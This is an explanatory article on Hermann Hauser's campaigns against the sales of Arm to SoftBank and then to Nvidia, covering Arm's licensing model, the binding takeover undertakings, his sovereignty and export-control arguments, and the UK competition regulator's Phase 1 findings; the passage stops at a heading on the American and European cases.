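# Hermann Hauser on the Sale of Arm and Nvidia's Failed Takeover

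## Arm's business and Hauser's objection to the 2016 sale to SoftBank

Arm is a company in Cambridge, England, that designs processors, the parts of a chip that carry out a program's instructions. Other firms pay to build its designs into their own chips, and nearly every smartphone contains one. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, bought Arm in 2016 and agreed four years later to sell it to Nvidia, an American chip maker. Hermann Hauser, who helped create Arm, publicly opposed both sales. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned their deal in February 2022 under regulatory pressure, before any authority had issued a final prohibition.

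Hauser, a physicist from Vienna, took his doctorate at Cambridge and in 1978 started Acorn Computers there with Chris Curry. Acorn's engineers designed the first Arm processor in the 1980s for the company's own machines. In November 1990 Acorn, Apple and the American chip firm VLSI Technology moved the work into a separate company. Acorn contributed twelve employees, Apple provided money and VLSI supplied design tools. Hauser had left Acorn by then and was running a start-up developing a handheld computer around an Arm chip. In 1997 he co-founded Amadeus Capital Partners, a technology venture capital firm.

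The press usually calls Hauser Arm's founder, but lists of the company's founders instead name Robin Saxby, its first chief executive, and twelve engineers. Hauser's claim to the title rests on his work before Arm became a company. As co-founder of Acorn, he oversaw the development of the first Arm processors, according to The Chip Letter's *Arm, the UK and Apple*. Meyer (2016), in *Why SoftBank Is Spending $32 Billion on ARM*, calls him "partly responsible" for the spin-out. In a letter to The Times that Amadeus Capital (2016) republished, Hauser calls himself "one of the founders".

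### How Arm earns its money

Arm licenses its chip designs to customers, and it sold no chips of its own until March 2026, when it introduced a processor for data centres. Each licensee pays a fee for the licence and then a royalty on every chip that contains Arm's technology, under agreements that typically run for several years, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). In the year to March 2026, royalties brought in $2.6bn and licence fees $2.3bn, according to heise online's *ARM*.

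The model works because Arm can license one design to many firms and charge each a fraction of what it would spend developing the design alone. Massoudi, Fontanella-Khan and colleagues (2016), in *SoftBank to acquire UK’s Arm Holdings for £24.3bn*, reported for the Financial Times that licensees shipped 15 billion Arm-based chips in 2015, nearly half of them for mobile devices. Arm's revenue from licences and royalties that year was £968m, or about six pence a chip.

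Arm sells two kinds of licence. An implementation licence gives the customer a finished processor design to build into a chip alongside its own components. An architecture licence gives the customer only the instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands, and the customer's own engineers design a processor to carry out those commands. Software written for Arm's instruction set can run on either kind of processor. Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), its yearly filing for American investors, lists as a business risk that customers may prefer the architecture licence, because they then do not need Arm's processor designs. They still depend on Arm for the instruction set.

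Many of these customers compete with one another. Arm lists Intel and AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek, Amazon and Microsoft, and Nvidia among them. They have to tell Arm some of their plans so that its next designs suit their next products, and they will do so only if they are confident that Arm will not favour a competitor with earlier access or better terms. Arm warns in its annual report that if important customers came to see a conflict of interest because Arm had begun to sell chips itself, they might withhold sensitive information about future products, demand better terms, move to another architecture or sue. Five customers supply 57% of its revenue, so losing even one or two would hurt. Hauser calls Arm "the Switzerland of the semiconductor industry" for its neutrality, which on this account is a good part of what licensees pay for.

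### SoftBank's offer and the promises attached to it

On 18 July 2016, less than four weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, SoftBank announced an agreed offer of £17 in cash for each Arm share. The offer valued Arm at £24.3bn, of which SoftBank would pay about £24.0bn because it already held 1.42% of the shares (SoftBank, 2016). The price was 43% above the previous Friday's close and 41% above Arm's highest ever close. The valuation was about 70 times Arm's net income for the previous year. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, was betting on the "internet of things", the spread of small connected processors into everyday objects. He told reporters that he had met Arm's chairman, Stuart Chambers, only two weeks earlier.

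SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British staff within five years. Such promises had a poor reputation in Britain. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury, it told investors it believed it could keep a factory near Bristol open, then announced the closure weeks after the takeover. The Takeover Panel, which polices bids for British listed companies, criticised Kraft publicly but did not fine it, as City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* recounts. A 2014 dispute over the drug company Pfizer's pledges in its failed bid for AstraZeneca led the Panel to rewrite its rules.

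Since January 2015 those rules have distinguished statements of intention from post-offer undertakings. A statement of intention must be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it, but the bidder may later change course. A post-offer undertaking is binding. Its terms must be precise enough for an outsider to check, the bidder must report to the Panel in writing, and the Panel can ask a court to enforce it. Bidders may choose either, and SoftBank was the first to choose the binding form, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Takeover Code* (2016). It did so under political pressure. The business secretary, Greg Clark, had said that the government wanted the job commitments made binding, as Meyer (2016) noted in *Why SoftBank Will Have to Keep Its Job Promises*. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton monitored compliance.

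The undertakings covered British headcount, headcount abroad, the share of technical staff and the Cambridge headquarters. The headquarters undertaking was weak. Thornton (2016), a barrister who had acted for Arm, reported in *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* the court's observation that SoftBank need only keep a presence in Cambridge "designated" as the global headquarters. It did not have to hold board meetings there. A legal briefing published by Conventus Law (2016) pointed out that SoftBank's plan to keep most of the leaders of Arm's product groups in the city was only a statement of intention. So was the plan to preserve what SoftBank called Arm's "partnership-based business model", meaning its neutrality. None of the undertakings dealt with a resale.

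SoftBank kept the promises on staff numbers. Arm had 1,749 British employees on 5 September 2016, the day the deal closed, which set a target of 3,498. Manners (2020), in *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year*, calculated that Arm was 490 short with a year to go. Its British workforce passed 3,500 in 2021, according to UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022). Staff abroad rose too, from about 2,650 to about 3,450. Arm gave the same Cambridge address for its head office in 2025 as in 2016.

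The undertaking on jobs then expired, and within about a year Arm had cut some 700 British posts. That was a fifth of its British workforce and roughly 40% of the jobs added under the pledge, according to Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest*; Arm cut another 550 jobs in the rest of the world. Sources at Arm told Corfield (2022), in *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal*, that the cuts had fallen mainly on administrative staff. SoftBank had kept its binding promise for as long as it lasted, and even after the cuts Arm employed around 2,800 people in Britain, some 1,000 more than when SoftBank arrived.

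### Hauser's objections in July 2016

Within hours, Hauser called Arm the proudest achievement of his life and the proposed sale "a sad day for me and for technology in Britain" in a tweet that Evertiq later quoted. He objected mainly to the loss of British control. In the interview reported in the BBC's *ARM founder says Softbank deal is 'sad day' for UK tech*, he said that Arm determined the architecture of the next generation of processors and that Japan would now decide what came next. He also said that Arm had sold more chips in 2015 than Intel had in its whole history. Arm's licensees had actually sold those chips, but the comparison conveys how many products depended on decisions made in Cambridge. In his letter to The Times the next day, he denied that nostalgia had moved him and called Arm's loss of independence a loss to the UK.

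Hauser also argued that Arm did not need a buyer. It was very profitable and held about $1bn in cash, while SoftBank carried heavy debts. IBTimes UK's *ARM founder laments SoftBank takeover as 'loss to UK'* quotes him as saying "I'm worried about the inverse", meaning that money might flow from Arm to its owner. He expected Arm to grow more slowly than it would have alone. SoftBank was borrowing up to ¥1.0 trillion of the ¥3.3 trillion price. It replied that an unlisted company could invest more patiently, and Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said he expected investment to continue as before. Arm's hiring over the next five years supports SoftBank's argument. The cuts of 2022 lend some support to Hauser's, since Corfield reports that heavy losses at SoftBank's investment fund had accelerated Arm's cost-cutting, although Arm attributed the lower headcount to a restructuring and the separation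 of one of its businesses.

Hauser's third argument was about the pound. He told the Financial Times that the bid was one of the "sad and unintended consequences" of Brexit, because a fall in sterling had made British companies cheap for foreigners. Segars and Son both denied that the referendum had played any part. In yen, Arm's market price was slightly higher in mid-July than before the vote, and SoftBank paid a 43% premium on top. Massoudi and colleagues calculated that the yen had gained about 11% against the pound since polling day, but Arm's shares had risen by 16.7% over the same weeks. Arm earns its money in dollars, which are worth more in sterling when the pound falls. Hauser's argument is stronger over a full year, since the pound had lost nearly 30% against the yen.

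In City A.M.'s *Arm founder bemoans “sad day” for British tech market*, Hauser called the bid "a good financial offer", praised Son as a visionary and predicted few problems in the short term. But he worried about the next five to ten years, when SoftBank would make the big strategic decisions in Japan.

Arm's market value rose by almost £7bn on the day of the announcement, and at the end of August 95% of investors backed the sale, according to City A.M.'s *SoftBank “not a good owner” for ARM laments Lord Myners*. Lord Myners, a former City minister, saw their support as an example of the City's habit of selling at a premium instead of investing for the future. He complained that Germany, Japan or the United States would have treated the sale of such a company as a question of national significance. He also doubted that anyone could enforce SoftBank's promises, but the Panel's new rules and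 the 2021 headcount do not support that doubt.

The government supported SoftBank's bid at once. Theresa May had become prime minister five days before the announcement, after a speech in which she criticised Kraft's conduct and said that Britain should be able to defend important industries from foreign buyers. Son telephoned her the day before he announced the bid. Her spokeswoman then called it good news for British workers and the economy, and May judged it to be in the national interest. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, described it as the largest investment ever made in Britain from Asia. SoftBank also consulted the government while drafting its undertakings. Ministers could point to promises of jobs and investment, which an auditor could check, but Hauser's objection was about who would direct Arm, and SoftBank had made few binding commitments on that.

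### Hauser's later account of his fears

In 2020, during Nvidia's bid for Arm, Tom Tugendhat, chair of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Hauser how his concerns differed from those he had held about SoftBank. In his reply, which the news site Reaction printed in full, Hauser wrote that he had voted against the 2016 sale but had not doubted Son's good intentions to retain Arm's business model, "which indeed he did". He wrote that he opposed the sale because he "foresaw exactly what is happening now": Britain would find it much harder to preserve Arm's independence once the company was foreign-owned.

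In 2016 Hauser doubted SoftBank's assurances. He said it would be "stupid" of the new owner to leave so important a company completely independent, and that Japanese managers would "infiltrate" it. But in the interviews that the BBC, City A.M. and the Financial Times published that July, he did not warn that SoftBank might resell Arm. He came closest when he expressed worry about the following five to ten years. SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia after a little over four years.

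The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because Hauser's doubts in 2016 were about Japanese executives running the company, while his concession in 2020 was about whether it licensed to all comers on even terms. He also explained that SoftBank had left the licensing model alone because it was a financial investor and had no problem with Arm's neutrality, whereas Nvidia was itself a licensee and competed with many of the others. On that reasoning, Son's good faith mattered less than SoftBank's line of business, and Arm's neutrality was safe only until SoftBank found a buyer with different interests. Hauser no longer had a financial stake in the outcome, because he had been obliged to sell all his Arm shares to SoftBank in 2016. He told Tugendhat that this left him free to speak his mind.

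## Hauser's case against Nvidia, 2020 to 2022

On 13 September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia, a Californian maker of graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once and had become the usual hardware for artificial intelligence. The companies valued the deal at $40bn. Under the announced terms (Arm, 2020), Nvidia would give SoftBank 44.3 million of its own shares, then worth $21.5bn, and $12bn in cash, $2bn of it on signing. Arm's employees would receive another $1.5bn in Nvidia shares. SoftBank would receive up to $5bn more, in cash or shares, only if Arm met financial targets. Because the agreement fixed the number of shares SoftBank would receive, the price would move with Nvidia's stock. The companies allowed about 18 months to complete the deal, which required approval in Britain, the European Union, the United States and China.

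### The campaign from August to October 2020

Hauser began objecting before there was a deal. At the end of July 2020, he told the BBC that a sale to Nvidia would be a disaster but was very unlikely. A week later, he told the BBC that the reports now looked credible. In the interview, published as BBC's *Hermann Hauser*, he acknowledged that SoftBank had kept its promises on Cambridge and jobs, but he expected Nvidia to turn Arm into one of its divisions and make the decisions in America.

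The day after the announcement, Hauser published an open letter to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and invited people to co-sign it at savearm.co.uk. In it he objected to the sale over jobs, Arm's neutrality and, "most importantly for the long term", economic sovereignty. On BBC radio that morning he called the sale "an absolute disaster for Cambridge, the UK, and Europe". The campaign had more than 2,000 signatures when Reaction reported on it in October.

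Hauser revised the letter within days. In the first version, reprinted in English in 芯视点's *Arm创始人发表公开信,呼吁政府救救Arm* (2020), he asked for job guarantees only in Cambridge and told Johnson that history would remember him for delivering Britain "into American vassalage". In the later version, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *ARM创始人发表公开信,呼吁英国政府救救ARM*, he asked for guarantees for all of Arm's British staff and toned down the ending, but still warned that Britain was becoming a "US vassal state". Williams (2020), in *The sale of Arm is a test case for silicon nationalism*, suggested that he had chosen the word "vassal" to appeal to Dominic Cummings, Johnson's adviser, who wanted Britain to build trillion-dollar technology companies. Downing Street reportedly feared that without such companies the country would become a "technological vassal".

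The first response from Whitehall was discouraging. Williams quotes one source saying that blocking the sale would be "four years too late as it's SoftBank's to sell". In a Commons debate on 21 September, Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, repeated Hauser's argument about neutrality and asked for binding conditions. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative, replied that companies like Arm needed certainty and access to capital. He said intervention would make British markets less attractive to "the Hermann Hausers of tomorrow". BCS, the professional body for IT, polled its members that month and received about 1,770 responses, representing only about 3% of its membership. Of those who responded, 70% favoured government intervention.

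Tom Tugendhat then asked Hauser to set out his views for the Foreign Affairs Committee. Hauser's reply, which The Guardian (2020) reported on 12 October, is the fullest statement of his case. In it he corrected or strengthened several points from the open letter.

### Neutrality and market power

Hauser argued that Nvidia, as Arm's owner, would decide when its own competitors among the 500 or more licensees received new designs. If Arm produced a processor good enough to take the server market from Intel, Nvidia would have little reason to license it to every competitor. "It just does not make business sense", he wrote to Tugendhat. SoftBank made no chips, so it had no such motive to withhold designs.

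He had put this more starkly in an interview before the deal, quoted in Slashdot's *ARM Co-Founder Hermann Hauser* (2020). He said Nvidia had an interest in destroying Arm because it would gain far more than the $40bn it was paying. Much of his case depends on that comparison, because driving licensees away would cost Nvidia the fees and royalties it had just bought. The strategy would be profitable only if the extra profit on Nvidia's own chips exceeded that loss. Hauser did not estimate either amount. He also told the BBC that licensees would look for an alternative to Arm, which seems to conflict with his prediction of a lasting monopoly. He argued that they would have to "scramble" to create their own architecture, and Nvidia would pull ahead while they did.

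In the October letter he predicted that Nvidia could become "the quasi monopoly supplier of microprocessors to the world". Arm's designs were already in 95% of mobile phones. Apple had begun moving its Mac computers from Intel's architecture to Arm's, and Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing. Hauser called servers "the real prize", because they were Intel's most lucrative market and Arm's processors used less power.

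Arm's share of the phone market, however, was a share of chip designs, which it had won without Nvidia. Apple, Qualcomm and others sold the chips, so buying Arm would not by itself have made Nvidia the supplier. For that, Nvidia would have had to withhold designs from the other firms or give them worse terms. Hauser's prediction of a monopoly therefore depended on his prediction about Arm's neutrality.

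In spring 2021 he thought he had found evidence for both. Nvidia had announced Grace, an Arm-based processor that would connect to its graphics chips through NVLink, a fast link available only to Nvidia. *Arm Pioneer* (RealNeoMorpheus, 2021) reports that Hauser told The Telegraph this would lock customers in and showed that Nvidia would compete unfairly with other makers of Arm-based servers, such as Amazon and Fujitsu. Nvidia replied that he did not understand Grace, which it had begun developing long before the deal with technology available to every licensee. The reply is partly convincing. Nvidia had built Grace without owning Arm, so the chip could not show how Nvidia would treat Arm's licensees if it became their supplier. But Grace did confirm that Nvidia meant to compete in servers, where Hauser thought it had most to gain from favouring itself.

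### Jobs and the demand for binding promises

In the open letter, Hauser predicted that Arm's headquarters would move to the United States and that jobs and influence would follow. He said the same had happened when Kraft bought Cadbury. Nvidia had promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and build an AI research centre there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no number for future staff but said, "We want more great engineers not fewer" (Kahn, 2020, *Why Nvidia's purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector*).

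Hauser's response was "Do not believe any statements which are not legally binding", according to Slashdot's *ARM Co-Founder Starts 'Save Arm' Campaign To Keep Independence*. Arm's job cuts after SoftBank's undertaking lapsed support his warning. SoftBank's undertakings ran until September 2021 and the companies expected to complete the sale around March 2022, so Nvidia would have taken over with no binding promise on British jobs unless the government obtained a new one. Hauser had less evidence for his claim that the headquarters would "inevitably" move.

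Nvidia later moved towards Hauser's position. In February 2021 he accused the company of trying to deceive regulators about Arm's business model, and an Nvidia spokesperson replied that it was "very happy to put legally binding agreements behind all our commitments". Zafar pointed out in *NVIDIA Willing To Enter Legally Binding Agreements For Arm Deal Commitments* that it was unclear whether those commitments included the business model or would stop Nvidia from selling its products and Arm's as a single package.

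### Three questions about sovereignty

Hauser told Tugendhat that every country should ask three questions about a critical technology:

1. Does the country have the technology itself?
2. If not, does it have several suppliers from different, stable and reliable countries?
3. If not, does it have guaranteed and unrestricted access, for at least five years, to the monopoly or oligopoly suppliers of a single country?

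A country needs to answer yes to only one of the questions. If every answer is no, it must do "whatever it takes" to change one of them, or accept that another government can decide whether it may use its own computer systems. Hauser compared those systems to water and electricity supplies.

He wrote that the Nvidia takeover would make all three answers no for Britain, which implies that at least one was yes under SoftBank. The first is the most likely, because engineers in Cambridge designed the processors, although he had complained in 2016 that Japan would decide their direction. The second was arguably yes too. Intel and AMD, which use the rival x86 instruction set, are both American, so a Japanese-owned Arm gave Britain a source outside the United States, and a sale to Nvidia would have removed it. The third answer would be no under either owner, because an export ban would override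 Arm's licences, even though they run for several years.

The first answer is harder to settle than Hauser allowed. Nvidia said it would expand Arm's base in Cambridge and keep its intellectual property registered in Britain, so the technology would still have been physically in the country. Britain would have lost it only if the American government gained the power to decide who could use it. The test also makes Britain look more self-sufficient before the sale than it was. By Hauser's own account, Intel dominated servers, so British data centres already relied on an American supplier. Arm's designs also need factories to make the chips, and most of those are in Asia.

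He also wanted Britain to keep Arm as a bargaining counter. In the open letter he called it the country's "most powerful trade weapon", because Apple, Samsung, Sony and Huawei all depended on it. This is hard to reconcile with his case for neutrality. If a British government threatened to withhold Arm's designs in a trade dispute, licensees would have the same reason to leave as they would under an owner that favoured its own chips. In a letter in October he gave Britain the milder role of "honest go-between" for the United States and China, but he still described Arm as a weapon.

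In January 2021, Hauser and BCS took the sovereignty argument to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, in a joint submission, Hauser (2021), in *Anticipated acquisition by NVIDIA of Arm's Intellectual Property Group business*. When it invited comments, the CMA (2021) had explained that the law did not let it consider employment or industrial strategy, and that national security was a matter for ministers. Hauser and BCS therefore presented the loss of sovereignty as a harm to competition. They argued that if American officials could stop British firms from exporting products that contained Arm technology, those firms would be at a disadvantage against their rivals. This argument is logical, but it depends on the same disputed claim about American export controls.

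### Who would decide where Arm could sell

Hauser claimed that the decision about who Arm could sell to would be made "in the White House and not in Downing Street". In the first version of the open letter he asked for British companies to be exempt from "CFIUS regulation". CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. It does not license exports, so an exemption would not have helped a British manufacturer that wanted to sell to China. Zeichner repeated the mistake in the Commons, where he said that CFIUS would give the Trump administration control over exports of Arm's technology and quoted a similar warning from Tugendhat.

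In the revised letter, Hauser replaced CFIUS with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American economic sanctions. OFAC was closer to the right agency, because sanctions can forbid dealings with particular countries and companies, but the US Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial chip technology. He described the request correctly in an interview that week for fDi Intelligence's *US buyout of UK chip designer Arm sparks backlash*, asking for an exemption from US export controls, and in October he referred to "US export regulations".

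Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, countered that American controls depended on where a technology was designed and licensed, not on its owner's nationality. He said most of Arm's technology came from Britain or elsewhere outside the United States, so it mostly fell outside those controls. Huang agreed that the purchase would not change the legal jurisdiction.

Hauser answered in the October letter that this would not stay true for long. Nvidia planned to offer its graphics technology through Arm's licences, and he thought it naive to expect its Silicon Valley engineers not to work on Arm's processors too. He argued that American designs would then "contaminate" Arm's until US rules applied to the whole. Nvidia's announcement confirmed the plan to add its technology to Arm's licensing portfolio. US export rules do generally cover a foreign product once controlled American content exceeds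 a quarter of its value, or a tenth for sales to embargoed countries.

Segars was therefore right about Arm's existing designs, and Hauser had a reasonable case about future ones. The spread of American control would have depended on how closely Nvidia mixed the two companies' work. If Arm had kept offering processors designed entirely outside the United States, licensees could have chosen those.

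American policy could still have affected Arm under a non-American owner. In May 2020, as Williams recounts, the Trump administration extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that other companies, including foreign-owned ones, made outside the United States with American software. An American parent company might also follow its government's wishes without a legal order. Darren Jones, chair of the Commons business committee, raised that possibility in a letter asking the business secretary about decisions Nvidia might take "within the political context in the United States" (Jones, 2020).

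### Hauser's conditions and the golden share

In his October letter, Hauser asked for three legally binding undertakings if the government allowed the sale. Nvidia would have to secure and expand Arm's jobs in Britain, keep licensing on equal terms with no preference for itself, and keep enough American technology out of Arm's designs to avoid US export rules. The third condition was more practical than the exemption he had requested in September, because Nvidia could control what went into Arm's designs but only the US government could grant an exemption. However, the condition would have prevented much of the technical integration for which Nvidia was buying Arm.

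Hauser preferred a stock market listing. In August he told the BBC that a financially stretched government could not be expected to provide cash, and that a statement of industrial strategy mattered more. By September he was asking Johnson to have the government invest £1-2bn as the main early investor in a London listing. In return it would receive a golden share, which would let it veto a future sale of Arm however small its stake. At Nvidia's offer price of about £31bn, this investment would have bought 3% to 6% of the company. He cited the government's rescue of OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company, as a precedent. He said the rescue cost £500m, but the BBC reported the figure as $500m, or about £378m.

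Most of the money would have to come from others. Hauser proposed in The Sunday Telegraph that Apple, Sony, Samsung, NXP, Qualcomm and Infineon should invest, because as licensees they all had an interest in Arm's neutrality, according to Telecompaper's summary, *Arm founder wants UK govt to block Nvidia deal* (2020). In October he also proposed British pension funds as investors and suggested a second listing in New York or Shanghai.

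A golden share would have addressed the problem Hauser said he had foreseen in 2016, that a foreign owner could sell Arm to anyone. It would not have changed US export rules, and ministers could not impose the plan alone. They could intervene against Nvidia's purchase, but SoftBank would still have had to agree to a listing and accept the price investors would pay.

### Hauser's interest in Graphcore

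Hauser had no financial interest in Arm, as he told Tugendhat, but he did have one in a competitor of Nvidia. His venture firm, Amadeus Capital, was an early investor in Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs AI chips. Toon's (2016) announcement of Graphcore's first funding round, *Graphcore secures $30m in funding to accelerate AI*, quoted Hauser praising the team and a Samsung executive describing the company as "challenging Nvidia". While the campaign was under way, Graphcore raised another round at a valuation of $2.77bn, and Ontario Teachers' *Graphcore raises $222 million in Series E Funding Round* still listed Amadeus among the investors.

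In the Sunday Telegraph article, Hauser had also urged the government to encourage a merger of Arm and Graphcore, which he said could help create a trillion-pound British company. Nvidia's price for Arm and Graphcore's valuation together came to about a thirtieth of that. Graphcore also opposed the Nvidia deal at the CMA, which Hauser himself disclosed in an interview with CNBC. Competition Policy International's *Graphcore asks UK watchdog to block Nvidia's Arm acquisition* identified him as an investor in Graphcore through Amadeus. But he did not mention Graphcore in the October letter, where he presented himself as having no interest in Arm, or in the joint submission to the CMA, which named him as a partner at Amadeus.

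His statement to Tugendhat was accurate about Arm, but a reader would also have wanted to know about Graphcore. Amadeus stood to gain if regulators kept Arm's designs out of a rival's control, and it might have gained more from a merger on good terms. That is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the merger in particular, but it has less bearing on his other arguments, because anyone can check how export rules work or whether Nvidia competed with Arm's licensees. It also doesn't explain his opposition to foreign ownership, since he had objected just as publicly in 2016 to SoftBank, which made no chips. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, according to Tech.eu, which put both British companies under the same Japanese owner.

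## Nvidia and Arm's case for the deal, and what regulators found

Nvidia and Arm made their fullest case for the deal on 20 December 2021, when several regulators were already investigating it. Their submission to the CMA, *Anticipated Acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited* (Nvidia and Arm, 2021), replied to the regulator's July report and to the British government's November decision to order a longer investigation. The companies argued that Hauser and the deal's other opponents were defending a version of Arm that would soon disappear whatever the regulators did.

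### Arm's prospects without Nvidia

SoftBank had paid for Arm to hire engineers and enter new markets. The companies wrote that this phase was over and that SoftBank would leave "one way or another". On that view, regulators had to compare Nvidia with stock market investors as Arm's next owner. SoftBank had considered a listing in 2019 and again in early 2020, and both times decided a listing would not earn enough. Segars said the pressure for quick revenue and profit would "suffocate our ability to invest, expand, move fast and innovate".

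Nvidia and Arm said that Arm's revenues were flat, its costs were rising and its main market, phones, was saturated. They predicted that shareholders would make Arm cut spending on data centres and PCs, where x86 processors dominated. Intel and AMD supplied more than 95% of data centre processors. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell had all tried to sell Arm-based server chips and given up. When Nvidia built a supercomputer in Britain for medical research, it bought AMD processors because it could not find suitable Arm-based ones.

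The companies said that SoftBank had approached Nvidia, and that Nvidia saw a chance to build up an alternative to x86. Nvidia sold graphics chips that work alongside other firms' processors, so more competition among processor makers would increase demand for its products. It offered to expand Arm's engineering teams, including a new British group that would design processors for data centres and PCs.

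The companies also disputed that Arm was neutral. Arm had let some customers pay for early access to faster designs, charged licensees different fees and invested in two of them, Marvell and the server chip start-up Ampere. An independent Arm could sell exclusive early access to the highest bidder, whereas Nvidia was offering to bind itself to license to everyone without discrimination. This is a fair correction to Hauser's comparison of Arm with Switzerland, but Arm sold no chips at the time, so it had no products of its own to favour. The CMA also concluded from the same facts that if Arm could already treat licensees differently, it would be able to favour Nvidia after a merger.

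Hauser feared that Nvidia would refuse to license Arm's designs to its competitors. Nvidia and Arm argued that this would be self-defeating. Arm licenses designs for chips that reach the market years later, so Nvidia would lose licence fees immediately and wait years for any extra sales. It would also anger licensees that were its own customers and suppliers. The companies added that the authorities had identified no Nvidia document describing such a plan.

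### Supporters and opponents among the licensees

MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell publicly supported the deal. Qualcomm, its most prominent opponent, told the American, European, British and Chinese authorities in February 2021 that it objected, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Sues to Block Nvidia's Planned Arm Acquisition* (2021).

Nvidia and Arm attributed the split to the kind of licence each company used. The three supporters held implementation licences, so they would benefit if Nvidia paid for better Arm designs. Qualcomm held an architecture licence and had spent $1.4bn on Nuvia, a start-up whose engineers would design processors for Qualcomm alone. Weaker Arm designs would make it easier for Qualcomm to compete with firms such as MediaTek that relied on them.

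That gave Qualcomm a plausible commercial motive, but it does not explain why the opposition was so broad. The CMA's July report, *NVIDIA* (2021), recorded that many licensees of both kinds thought Nvidia would be able to cut off their access to Arm's technology. Most of the customers and competitors that answered the CMA's questions about data centres raised concerns. Even the supporters had mentioned a need for safeguards in their public comments. Hauser had told Tom Tugendhat in October 2020 that "so many of the licensees" were against the deal, and the CMA's evidence supports him.

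### What the CMA found at Phase 1

The July report concluded a Phase 1 review, whose findings are provisional. In Phase 1, the CMA asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" that a merger will substantially lessen competition. If there is, it usually opens an in-depth Phase 2 investigation, where it applies the stricter test of whether such harm is more likely than not.

The CMA found a realistic prospect of harm in the worldwide supply of:

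- processors for data centre servers
- graphics chips for data centres
- smart network cards for data centres
- the main chips in high-performance connected devices
- the main chips in cars' driver-assistance and entertainment systems
- the main chips in games consoles

Licensees had similar worries about PCs, but the CMA did not have enough time or information to reach a conclusion on them.

The CMA's main concern was foreclosure, where a merged company uses its control of something its rivals need to shut them out or weaken them. The CMA considered whether Nvidia could do this with Arm's designs, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether this would harm competition.

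Smart network cards are the clearest example. They connect a server to a network, and their own processors take over networking, storage and security tasks from the server's main processor. Nvidia sold them through its Mellanox business, competing with Intel, Broadcom, Marvell and others. The merging companies' own figures showed that cards with Arm-based processors made up 90% to 100% of sales. Even Intel, which had its own x86 designs, used Arm's designs in its cards.

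If Nvidia owned Arm, it could refuse to license Arm's next processor design to a competing card maker, charge more for it, release it late or provide less engineering help. The competitor's existing contract might cover current designs, but not necessarily later ones. The competitor could look for another supplier, but many card makers rated the alternatives as weak at best, both then and for the next five years. These included RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence fee. Changing instruction sets would also require redesigning hardware and software. The competitor's next card would probably be late or less capable, and some of its customers would buy Nvidia's instead.

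The CMA thought Nvidia would gain more from those sales than Arm would lose in fees. Nvidia's share of the market by value had risen from less than 5% in 2018 to between 10% and 20% in 2020, and Huang expected the cards to become a $10bn market. Buyers told the CMA they saw the other Arm-based cards as alternatives to Nvidia's, so Nvidia could expect to win some of the sales its competitors lost.

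Nvidia and Arm disputed this. They said any existing processor technology was good enough for a network card, and that Arm often did not know what its customers were designing, so it could not single out card makers. Licensees told the CMA that they routinely gave Arm such details. Nvidia and Arm also argued that by singling out card makers, Nvidia would risk the fees that Broadcom and Marvell paid for designs they used in many other products. Both firms made network cards and still supported the deal, so they either doubted the threat or expected Nvidia's promises to protect them.

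The CMA's case was weaker for the main processors in data centres. Arm-based chips had less than 5% of that market in 2020, and Intel and AMD did not need Arm's designs. The CMA relied on Arm's growth and on forecasts, including SoftBank's prediction to its investors that Arm's share would exceed 25% by 2028. The companies replied that some of Arm's forecasts were out of date and that Intel had begun offering to license x86 designs in March 2021. But licensees would also have to use Intel's factories, and the CMA doubted that many would want to depend on a competitor.

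The CMA also saw too little evidence that an independent Arm would be unable to invest. Nvidia had agreed to pay $40bn for the company, which was hard to reconcile with such poor prospects. Nvidia and Arm said that the price could reflect improvements only Nvidia would bring, but they did not give the CMA enough evidence for this.

For games consoles, the CMA compared the revenue available from selling chips with the licensing revenue at risk, a comparison missing from Hauser's case, and concluded that the chip revenue was substantially greater. The published report omits the amounts because they are commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

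### Why the CMA rejected Nvidia's promises

In June 2021 Nvidia offered the CMA a behavioural remedy, a set of promises about its future conduct in return for approval. For five years it would keep Arm's licensing open, give all licensees equal and early access to new technology, let Arm-based products work with other companies' products, and protect licensees' confidential information. An independent trustee would monitor compliance.

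The CMA thought the promises were too hard to specify. Nvidia could commit to offering every competitor a licence, but the terms might still be unattractive, and no contract could fully define the quality of Arm's technical support. Competitors would be unable to see one another's contracts to check whether their own terms were fair.

Nvidia could also evade the promises without openly breaking them. It might steer Arm's research towards its own needs, or learn about a design while Arm's engineers were still developing it. Staff who had worked on a competitor's product could move to another part of the merged company and take their knowledge with them.

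Breaches would also be hard to detect. The trustee would rely on competitors to report them, but Nvidia would hold most of the evidence those competitors needed. The CMA also considered five years far too short, given how long chips take to develop. It concluded that no behavioural remedy would be clear-cut enough for Phase 1, although this did not rule out a different solution at Phase 2.

By December, Nvidia and Arm were describing a stronger offer. Nvidia would license every processor design it created, including those from its own engineers. An independent Arm Licensing Company, in which Nvidia would hold only a passive minority stake, would handle all customer contracts. The plan answered some objections about unequal terms and confidentiality. But the new company would only license and distribute designs, so Nvidia would still have directed the engineers who created them.

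The CMA was more sceptical of promises than Hauser, who had asked for a binding commitment to equal licensing if the sale went ahead.

### The American and European cases

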